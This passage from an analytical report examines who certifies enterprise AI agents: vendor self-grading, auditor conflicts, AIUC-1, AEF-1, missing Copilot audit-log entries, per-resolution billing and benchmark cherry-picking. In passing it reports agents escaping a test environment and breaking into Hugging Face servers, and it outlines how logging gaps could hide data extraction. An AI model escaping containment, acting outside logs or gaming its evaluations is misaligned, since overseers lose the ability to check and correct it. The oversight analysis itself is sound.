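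The "human proxy" remark is therefore slightly overstated. People who saw only the short description still refused 45% of harmful requests and 8% of harmless ones, so they were exercising some judgement. But a check that lets through more than half of the harmful requests is a poor basis for a certificate. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, and a bookkeeper might do better because they know the suppliers, or worse because they approve invoices all day.

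More detail doesn't help if it comes from the same source. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise a web-browsing agent. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed this, though the cart held two. In a later study with 12 participants, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

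An approval is worth more when the approver sees evidence from outside the agent, such as the delivery record in the wholesaler's own purchasing system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses the word "verified" also state who did the checking, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the agent and when they stopped checking. An accurate label for many approvals would be "approved by a bookkeeper, from the agent's summary".

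### When self-assessment works

The best objection to the principle is that many industries break it without disaster. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no government body approves a model before it goes on sale. This works because crashes are hard to hide, the regulator tests cars and can order recalls, and injured people can sue. Engineers can also examine the wreck, and can often tell whether the brakes or the driver failed.

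Enterprise agents meet these conditions only in part. Many of their failures are hard to see. If the agent never checks the delivery record and the timber happens to arrive, the approval looks exactly like a proper one.

Inspection is also weaker. The wholesaler can plant test invoices, but it can't examine the vendor's harness or built-in judge, and regulators seldom test ordinary invoice agents the way they test carmakers.

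Liability tends to fall on the wrong party. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that a colleague who signs off a change can face questions and sanctions, whereas nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has arranged it. Terms like ServiceNow's leave much of the responsibility for testing with the customer, who has the least access to the harness. If the wholesaler wants to prove that the agent caused a double payment, rather than the wholesaler's own settings, its main evidence may be a log that the vendor wrote.

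That last problem undermines the other safeguards, because inspectors and courts also need a record they can trust. A deployer should therefore set up the second record first, whoever certifies the agent. What else it needs depends on what is at stake. With a £5,000 cap and a monthly comparison against the bank statement, the wholesaler may reasonably accept the vendor's assessment of the rest. An agent that can change suppliers' bank details, or pay without a cap, needs a checker the vendor doesn't control. A vendor could narrow the gap between its own assessment and an independent one by letting customers keep their own record of every action, opening its graders to inspection and accepting liability for the failures they miss.

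## The objection that outside certifiers have conflicts of their own

In most certification schemes, the vendor chooses and pays the certifier, even if it doesn't control it. Sceptics say this only moves the conflict of interest from the vendor's engineers to a firm that wants the vendor's repeat business. Outside certification could even make matters worse, because buyers may trust an outside certificate more than a vendor's dashboard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

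As a hypothetical example, suppose an assessor charges the wholesaler's vendor £60,000 a year and expects four more years of work if its report is favourable. A strict report that loses the client costs the assessor £240,000, while a lenient one costs it something only if somebody finds out. If the chance of that is 5%, exposure would have to cost the assessor more than £4.8 million for leniency to be the worse financial choice.

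Few assessors are this calculating, and many would rather lose a client than sign a false report. But an assessor can usually be lenient without signing a false report, for example by accepting a screenshot as proof that a control works, or by testing only the kinds of invoice that the vendor suggests.

These conflicts do not make the vendor's own grade a better guide. The vendor's income depends on the agent, while the assessor may have a hundred other clients, so the assessor's conflict is usually smaller. Brundage (2026) also points out that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Sceptics have shown that a buyer needs to know who chose the assessor, who paid it and what it stands to lose.

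### Who paid for bond ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the grades through subscriptions. In the 1970s the large American agencies moved to the issuer-pays model, in which the company or bank that sells the bond pays for its rating.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974, which gave researchers a natural experiment. In a 2012 paper, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's started charging them too, its grades rose and the gap disappeared.

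This conflict of interest became more serious when banks began bundling thousands of home loans into one security and selling it in layers, with the safest layer repaid first. Many investors would buy that layer only if it had the top grade, AAA. A bank could show a draft deal to several rating agencies and hire the one that viewed it most favourably. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

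Fees were only part of the cause. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, so even an honest analyst using them would have given too many AAA grades.

A vendor of AI agents can shop for an assessor much as the banks did. Its assessor is also less likely to be exposed, because bond defaults are public, while an agent's wrong payment may never be discovered.

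### AIUC-1 and its several roles

AIUC-1, the certification scheme for individual agents, combines several of these pressures. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has written more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. A vendor goes through an annual audit, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter between audits. According to Schellman, an audit firm, the tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while an auditor that AIUC has accredited collects other evidence and writes the report. Schellman was the first auditor it accredited.

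For the invoice agent, AIUC might send supplier notes containing hidden instructions, and the auditor might ask who can change the payment cap. Outsiders design the attacks and repeat them every quarter, so a buyer can learn something from the results that the vendor's dashboard doesn't show. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, as Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results separately. A vendor can also pass some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

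AIUC-1 also leaves some important choices to the vendor. The vendor picks the auditor and, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent", decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. Zeltser writes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports, and sees the same risk with AIUC-1.

Schellman says that it works only as an assessor, never as a consultant or adviser, and that no conflict of interest affects its conclusions. But its description of the AIUC partnership includes "certification guidance" among its services. That may only mean explaining the steps. A buyer should ask whether Schellman also tells vendors how to pass, because an auditor that does so is partly judging its own advice.

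In 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), the head of Schellman, calls this promising in the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results unless the assessors are independent. The offering brings in a profession with long-standing rules on independence, but the company under examination still hires the examiner.

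AIUC's own conflict is probably larger than the auditor's. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Zeltser and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* both report the security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every stage. AIUC would sell few certificates if few vendors could meet its standard, and if it fails a vendor, it may lose an insurance customer as well as a certification client.

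Zeltser compares the arrangement to issuer-pays credit ratings. AIUC's admirers have made a similar comparison as a compliment. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist, describes the standard as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings.

AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business counters this conflict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Kvist compared passing the audit to having airbags, which earn a driver a better rate on car insurance. Vendors that pass could get better terms, which gives them a reason to improve. There is a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which fire insurers helped to finance in the 1890s because faulty wiring was costing them money.

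The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that AIUC earns commission and contingent commission on policies that a partner insurer carries. A contingent commission is a bonus that an insurer typically pays if claims stay low.

Suppose AIUC's clients pay £10 million in premiums, and AIUC receives 15% as ordinary commission and another 5% if claims stay below an agreed level (the percentages are invented). If claims reach £20 million, AIUC loses the £500,000 bonus but keeps £1.5 million, while the insurer pays the claims. AIUC might also lose its partner and its reputation, which could hurt it more. Still, if Mindgard is right about the structure, "directly" is too strong a word.

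The incentive also applies only to losses that lead to claims. The policy AIUC issued to ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. AIUC faces no claims from a certified vendor that buys no insurance, or over a duplicate payment that the wholesaler never notices. The partner insurer has the most reason to want strict tests, so the founders' argument would be much stronger if that insurer set the pass mark.

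### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independence

Rules for assessors could deal with some of these conflicts. Desai complains that the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining independence, but the AI Evaluator Forum had already published a definition in AEF-1, a standard and checklist dated 4 December 2025. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, a network whose founding members include RAND, a research organisation, and METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

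*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the part of AEF-1 that covers an evaluator's resources. An evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to the system, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. An assessor who could send the invoice agent only ten invoices chosen by the vendor would not have the required access.

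Section 2.2 requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity stakes held by the provider's competitors and anyone on the evaluation who also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's later *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or offer rewards that depend on its findings. If the Forum extended the rule on other business to agent vendors, AIUC would break it, because AIUC sells insurance to companies it certifies.

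The Forum's members have also faced criticism. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much AI safety research. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced how people and money move between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) replies that AEF-1 is full of loopholes.

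One loophole in AEF-1 is that it asks only about people who work for both sides at once, so it misses an evaluator who left the company last month or has an offer from it. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic but the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was correctly "No". Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR told its readers more than the question required.

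Another loophole is that section 2.2 bars the provider, but not its competitors, from controlling the assessor. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for clinical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

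Bak-Coleman also finds AEF-1 too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The general duty in section 2.4 arguably covers most of this already, since a pending job offer is plainly a potential conflict and an honest evaluator would disclose it. But a less scrupulous one could answer every specific question truthfully and leave the offer out, and many readers will read only the checklist. The Forum could close this gap by adding one question about job talks and another about the previous four years.

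Even with better questions, the wholesaler learns from disclosure only that a conflict exists and still has to guess how much it affected the result.

### Dependence on future access

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still depend on it for future access. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and declines donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes heavy use of the companies' models for free, and some of its assessments rely on access that only the companies can grant. Adan and colleagues, drawing on work by Meredith Whittaker, describe how researchers in this position feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access, even if nobody censors them. Bak-Coleman lists this among the pressures that AEF-1 cannot address.

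METR's work with OpenAI illustrates how much a company can decide about an outside investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and concentrated on one week of events, according to METR's report, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. One reader, commenting on a copy of the report titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, still blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms for access" and asked for powers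 like those of American air-crash investigators.

METR has tried to limit this dependence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could approve which non-public evidence METR published in its first Frontier Risk Report, but they had no editorial control. METR has also been careful about what it claims, and once insisted that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, partly because it had done that early work under a confidentiality agreement.

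Company employees who talk to an evaluator are more exposed. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and says it cannot do its work without a high degree of trust.

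Korbak says OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. The three also fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

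OpenAI did not describe the alleged breach in detail, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The case still matters to assessors, because they rely on employees to explain odd log entries or mention tests that nobody wrote up. If OpenAI is right, its staff may still become more guarded with METR, since few of them know exactly which disclosures were allowed. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished cooperation that it had arranged. In both cases, it would help if the company and the evaluator agreed in writing beforehand on what staff could share.

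The wholesaler's vendor could apply pressure more quietly, by answering a strict assessor's questions slowly or refusing it a test account the following year. An assessor that works from the wholesaler's own bank records and copies of the logs needs less from the vendor.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provides evidence that how assessors are paid changes what they report. Many polluting plants there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. At the time of the study, the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on the two-year experiment, which involved 473 plants, and described it in their 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting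 Firms*.

About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

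These are large effects from changes in who hires, pays and checks the auditor. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. In the earlier example of the £60,000 assessment, random assignment and pooled payment would remove most of the £240,000 that a strict report puts at risk, and repeat measurements would raise the 5% chance of exposure.

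AI agents are a harder case for two reasons. An engineer can recheck a plant by climbing the same chimney and taking a fresh reading, but rereading a vendor's log gives no new evidence about the agent, so a recheck has to include new test invoices or a comparison with the bank's records. The Gujarat regulator could also punish a plant that failed, while the vendor of an invoice agent may lose only its certification badge.

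### Other ways to choose and pay an assessor

Random assignment would by itself stop a vendor from shopping for a lenient auditor. It requires someone with the authority to assign auditors and enough qualified firms to choose from, which a young market like agent certification may not have. A firm picked at random might never have seen the vendor's platform, and somebody would have to pay for the weeks it spent learning it. The auditor could still hope to sell the vendor other services or take a job there, so random assignment works best with a ban on both.

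If companies pay assessors through a common fund, no single company can cut off an assessor's income for a strict report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into such a fund, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, provide the first money. But the companies could together keep the fund small or its managers friendly to them. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator and that companies should hold no seats on its board. Flat contributions would also make careful vendors subsidise careless ones, whose agents take longer to test.

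Customers could pay instead, as investors once did for bond ratings. A £60,000 assessment shared among 500 customers would cost each of them £120. But a customer who waits can often learn the result for free. One common explanation for why rating agencies switched from charging investors is that photocopiers made their reports easy to share. Customers are also not always impartial. The wholesaler wants a candid assessment before it buys the agent, but would prefer a clean certificate once it has to reassure its bank.

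An insurer that pays the claims has a direct interest in strict tests and can recover their cost through premiums. But it cares only about insured losses, which don't cover everything that matters to a buyer. It can also respond to a faulty agent by raising premiums or excluding the risk, which leaves the fault in place. Relying on insurers works better if they don't earn money from selling certificates.

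The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, pay them with fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The government would also oversee the auditors directly. The proposal is closer than the others to the Gujarat system in how it assigns and pays auditors.

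Congress would have to create the clearinghouse, and somebody would have to pay for its staff before the fees came in. The opt-in design is a more serious weakness, because a vendor that expects a bad result can stay out, an option that a plant in Gujarat did not have. Another weakness is the risk of political influence. The Federation itself says that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence of federal agencies, and a company with political connections would have reason to target the body that picks the auditors. The proposal also focuses on the developers of AI models, so it might do little for a buyer of invoice agents.

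A private scheme could adopt some of these measures without waiting for Congress. AIUC already accredits its auditors, so it could also assign them to vendors. It could pay another firm to repeat a random tenth of the work, which would add roughly £6,000 to a £60,000 assessment. AIUC would still profit from selling certificates and insurance, so the repeat tests would be more credible if the partner insurer or an outside accreditation body chose the firm that ran them.

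## Whether vendor self-grading misleads buyers in practice

A dashboard can report everything in a log correctly and still miss nearly half of an agent's violations. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, and the harness logs 9,800 of them. The vendor's grader passes 9,702 of the logged actions, so the dashboard shows a 99.0% pass rate and 98 violations. If 80 of the 200 unlogged actions also broke the policy, the dashboard missed 80 of the agent's 178 violations.

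The true pass rate is 98.2%, so a buyer who compares percentages is only slightly misled. The number of violations matters more to someone who has to find the bad payments and recover the money. The example also assumes that unlogged actions break the policy far more often than logged ones (40% against 1%). If the gaps occurred at random, the 200 unlogged actions would include about two violations, and the dashboard would be nearly right. Gaps are dangerous when their cause also makes violations more likely, for example when an employee can choose to keep something out of the log.

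A vendor's figure can mislead because someone falsified it, chose a definition that flatters the product, or made a mistake. The public cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve mistakes and flattering definitions. There is little evidence of falsification.

### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions from their company's files. An audit log is supposed to record which files it opened, and customers rely on that log to investigate leaks and meet legal duties. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the security researcher who has also criticised AIUC's several roles, noticed by chance that some entries were missing while he was testing a product that reads the log. He reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not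 link to it, Copilot supplied the summary and the log didn't show the file.

Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, describes the gap more narrowly. It says the log recorded that someone had used Copilot but omitted the name of the file. An investigator would still be unable to tell from the log whether a departing salesman had read the price list.

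Microsoft began reproducing the problem on 7 July. By 10 July Korman saw that Copilot's behaviour had changed, and on 2 August Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office365ITPros made a similar request after the fix and found the file details in the log. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical", and so did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track vulnerabilities. On 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

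Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had drawn attention to the flaw before Korman's report, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

The gap in the logs looks like an honest error. Nothing suggests that anyone at Microsoft intended it, so heise online's headline that Copilot "falsified" the logs is too strong. But Microsoft chose to stay silent about the gap afterwards. A company that had used the log to show a regulator which people read its personnel files in June 2025 would not have learned from Microsoft that the log might be wrong. The account of Microsoft's replies comes from Korman, whose firm sells security monitoring. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records no specific harm.

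A similar case became public in March 2026. It concerns Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product in which customers build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created an agent, made changes that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged, and waited 24 hours. Four kinds of change left no entry:

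- changing how users sign in to the agent
- changing the settings for its detailed logging, which includes conversations
- sharing it with other people
- publishing a new version

Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users, switched off its conversation log, published the modified agent and extracted the company's data, without leaving a record of the changes. Datadog describes this as a possible attack, not one that happened.

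Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025, and its retest in October found all four events in the log. By 13 November two of them, the changes to sign-in and to logging, had stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. An outside assessor running the same test would have passed the log in October and failed it a month later.

In another case from 2026, the fault was in a control, not the log. Customers can bar Copilot from using emails labeled confidential, but a coding error let it use those in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Customers first reported this on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The site remarks that the Sent Items folder was easy to test. An administrator checking the settings in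 late January would presumably have seen the rule switched on. TechInformed notes that public copies of Microsoft's notice don't disclose how many customers or emails the error affected.

### Agents sold per resolved case

Some vendors of customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves. The vendor's software determines which cases count as resolved, so its grading also determines the bill. Besides Fin, these vendors include Zendesk, which makes helpdesk software, HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, and Atlassian, which sets out its rules in *About customer service agent resolutions*.

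| Vendor | What counts as resolved | What the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | The agent gives an answer, and the person confirms that it helped or asks for nothing more | $0.99 |
| HubSpot | The agent shares a source or performs an action, and no qualifying handover to staff follows within 72 hours | $0.50 |
| Zendesk | The person asks for nothing more within 72 hours, and a language model judges from the text that the request was resolved | One resolution from a prepaid allowance |
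| Atlassian | The agent gives a complete answer without a handover, and a language model judges the case resolved | The count helps customers plan for future billing changes |

Fin treats 24 hours of silence after an answer as an "assumed resolution". Its help page confirms that the customer pays even if the person left out of frustration. However, the customer pays nothing if the agent's last message was a question, and Fin cancels the charge if the person returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a fuller version of the rules, explains how a customer can list every conversation it paid for.

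Suppose a builder asks the furniture wholesaler's agent when an order will arrive, gets the wrong date, and phones the next day. Under the published rules, a phone call isn't a return to the same conversation, so the wholesaler pays both the $0.99 and the wages of whoever answers. Sher describes an even odder case, in which the wholesaler has set the agent to collect some details from anyone who asks for a human, and the conversation counts as resolved if the person gives up at that point.

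One customer compared Fin's count with what had happened. Over four weeks, writes bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on the user forum of Intercom, the company behind Fin, the agent took part in 40 conversations and marked 16 as resolved. The customer read all 16 and judged that the agent had not solved nine of them. That would reduce a resolution rate of 40% to 17.5%. (The post says 12.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

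Even a random sample of 16 conversations would only place the share of false resolutions between about 30% and 80%, and this sample may be skewed because people with a grievance are more likely to post. The nine conversations would also have cost less than $9. The customer's main complaint was that the reports were useless for judging the agent.

In the same thread, Intercom corrected something it had told customers at an event that month, which was that they would not pay for a conversation if a member of staff replied after the agent. It now said that the charge depended on whether the person talking to the agent had asked for more help. Intercom called its earlier statement a mistake, which is believable, but the customer who pointed to the slide behind its chief product officer was understandably annoyed.

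Zendesk has tightened its definition of a resolution. Under the scheme it introduced in August 2024, some automatic replies counted as resolutions if nobody added to the ticket for 72 hours. Since 18 May 2026, a conversation that fails the language model's check counts only as "contained" and does not use up the customer's allowance. Vendors can evidently adopt stricter measures when customers care about the bill.

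Zendesk describes the judge that grades its agent as "our LLM". The judge reads only the text of the conversation, so it can't tell whether a delivery date is correct. If the judge and the agent run on the same model, the judge may also score the agent slightly too high, since all eleven models tested in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) favoured their own work.

Nobody seems to have published an independent check of billed resolutions across many customers. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit. Qualtrics sells software for measuring customer experience, and its survey doesn't show whether anyone billed those conversations as resolved.

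*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) comes closer to a proper check, because experts assessed 747 interactions from a working support chat. They found at least one error in 25.9% of interactions in the control group and in 9.3% of those handled by a newly trained agent. Many of the errors were small, such as an irrelevant question, and a separate assessment put critical errors at 0.7%. A buyer who saw only the new agent's 80.8% automation rate in the trial could not have known how often it made errors, because the rate could have been the same if the agent had performed worse.

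These billing rules use a measure that favours the vendors, but the vendors publish them, so a customer who reads them knows what it is paying for. But a manager who takes "40% resolved" on a dashboard to mean that 40% of people got what they needed is misled.

### Selective reporting of benchmark results

AI developers advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests that let buyers compare models. Benchmark scores differ from oversight dashboards, but developers have an incentive similar to that of dashboard vendors, and researchers have studied benchmark reporting more closely.

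The best-documented example concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by visitors' votes. Each visitor types a question and picks the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The paper estimates that choosing the best of 10 versions raises the score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of direct contests.

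Picking the best result from several versions of an agent inflates the score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose the wholesaler's vendor has ten versions of its invoice agent, each of which truly follows the policy 96% of the time, and tests each on a different random sample of 300 invoices. The best of the ten will score about 97.7% on average, by luck alone. The vendor can print that score in a brochure as a genuine test result, and a buyer can correct for the luck only if the vendor also discloses the other nine results.

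The companies that participated most in the Arena also learned the most about how it tests models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. They also found in an experiment that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A platform vendor that tunes its agent against its own built-in grader could similarly raise the agent's scores without making it any better at the customer's work.

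Many of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained that the Arena showed Cohere's model too rarely. They disclose this and say they ran private versions themselves to measure the effect. Their main recommendation is that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

The Arena began as an academic project, so the distortion came from an outside assessor whose rules let vendors withdraw bad results. A certifier that let vendors abandon a failing test and start again would have the same problem.

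The closest thing to an admission of deliberate distortion also concerns Llama 4. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports. A buyer who saw the scores side by side would have assumed that they all came from one model. This is a single remark, made after LeCun had left the company. *The Benchmark Trap* accepts that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

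Developers can also leave a subject out of their reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, says that the leading laboratories are disclosing less and that independent testing doesn't always confirm their results. Its chapter on responsible AI adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report scores on benchmarks for that subject.

The gap is probably wider for agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers working on the latest edition of the AI Agent Index found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 items they looked up. The gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. Leon Staufer, who led the update, says many developers describe the safety of the underlying model but say little or nothing about the agent built on it. An empty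 field could equally mean that the vendor hid a bad result or that nobody ran the test.

### When a vendor discloses a gap in its own records

Vendors sometimes publish their own shortcomings, which counts against a wholly cynical view of them. A help page for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, warned that the product's activity did not appear in audit logs or data exports, and Anthropic told customers not to use it for regulated work. Copilot had also been missing records, but Cowork customers who read the page could plan around the gap. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced a beta feature that gives enterprise customers records of Cowork sessions, and listed what the records still omit, such as sessions run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds.

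Assuming that every vendor behaves like this would be risky. Admitting that a product lacks a feature is easier than admitting that it has been giving customers wrong results. If a firm that sells invoice agents to wholesalers kept quiet about such errors, nobody outside the firm might notice.

### Why nobody knows how often it happens

Nearly all of this evidence is individual cases, so it can't show what share of vendors' dashboards mislead their customers. The cases are not a fair sample either. Microsoft appears repeatedly, but it has an enormous number of customers, and it publishes a list of the events its logs should contain. Datadog found the gaps in Copilot Studio by comparing that list with the log, which isn't possible when a vendor never says what it records. Several of the people who found the faults also sell monitoring or security products, which gives them a reason to look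 for faults and publicise them.

Falsification is the hardest of these problems to observe. Users can notice a missing log entry, and anyone can read a billing rule, but a vendor that invents results will try to hide it. To expose it, an outsider would need an employee to disclose it or a second record to check against, so the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that falsification is rare.

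Dai and colleagues counted misleading records, which is the closest the research on agents comes to measuring how often vendor self-grading misleads buyers. But their study covered what harnesses record, not how vendors grade those records.

A useful estimate would need a random sample of deployers to compare a month of dashboard results with records the vendor doesn't control, such as bank statements, delivery notes or calls to the help desk. The study would count both the failures the dashboards missed and the good work they wrongly marked as failures. Vendors confident in their dashboards would have good reason to help pay for the study, provided someone else chose the sample.

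## What a tamper-evident log proves and what it cannot prove

Suppose the wholesaler disputes the £4,180 timber payment in June, and the vendor produces its log from March. The log could be wrong because someone has edited it since, or because the harness recorded the payment incorrectly in the first place. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect later changes to its entries, a property called integrity. Completeness is a separate property, meaning that the log contains every relevant action. A log with perfect integrity can still omit a relevant action or describe it falsely.

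### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whether the input is one log entry or a year of them. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing £4,180 to £4,130 in an entry gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very good evidence that two pieces of data are the same.

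A log can also use digital signatures to identify who signed each entry. The vendor signs the entry's hash with a private key that only it holds, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this entry, but not that the entry is true, because the vendor could sign a false entry with the same key.

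In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording agents' decisions, uses the standard formula:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

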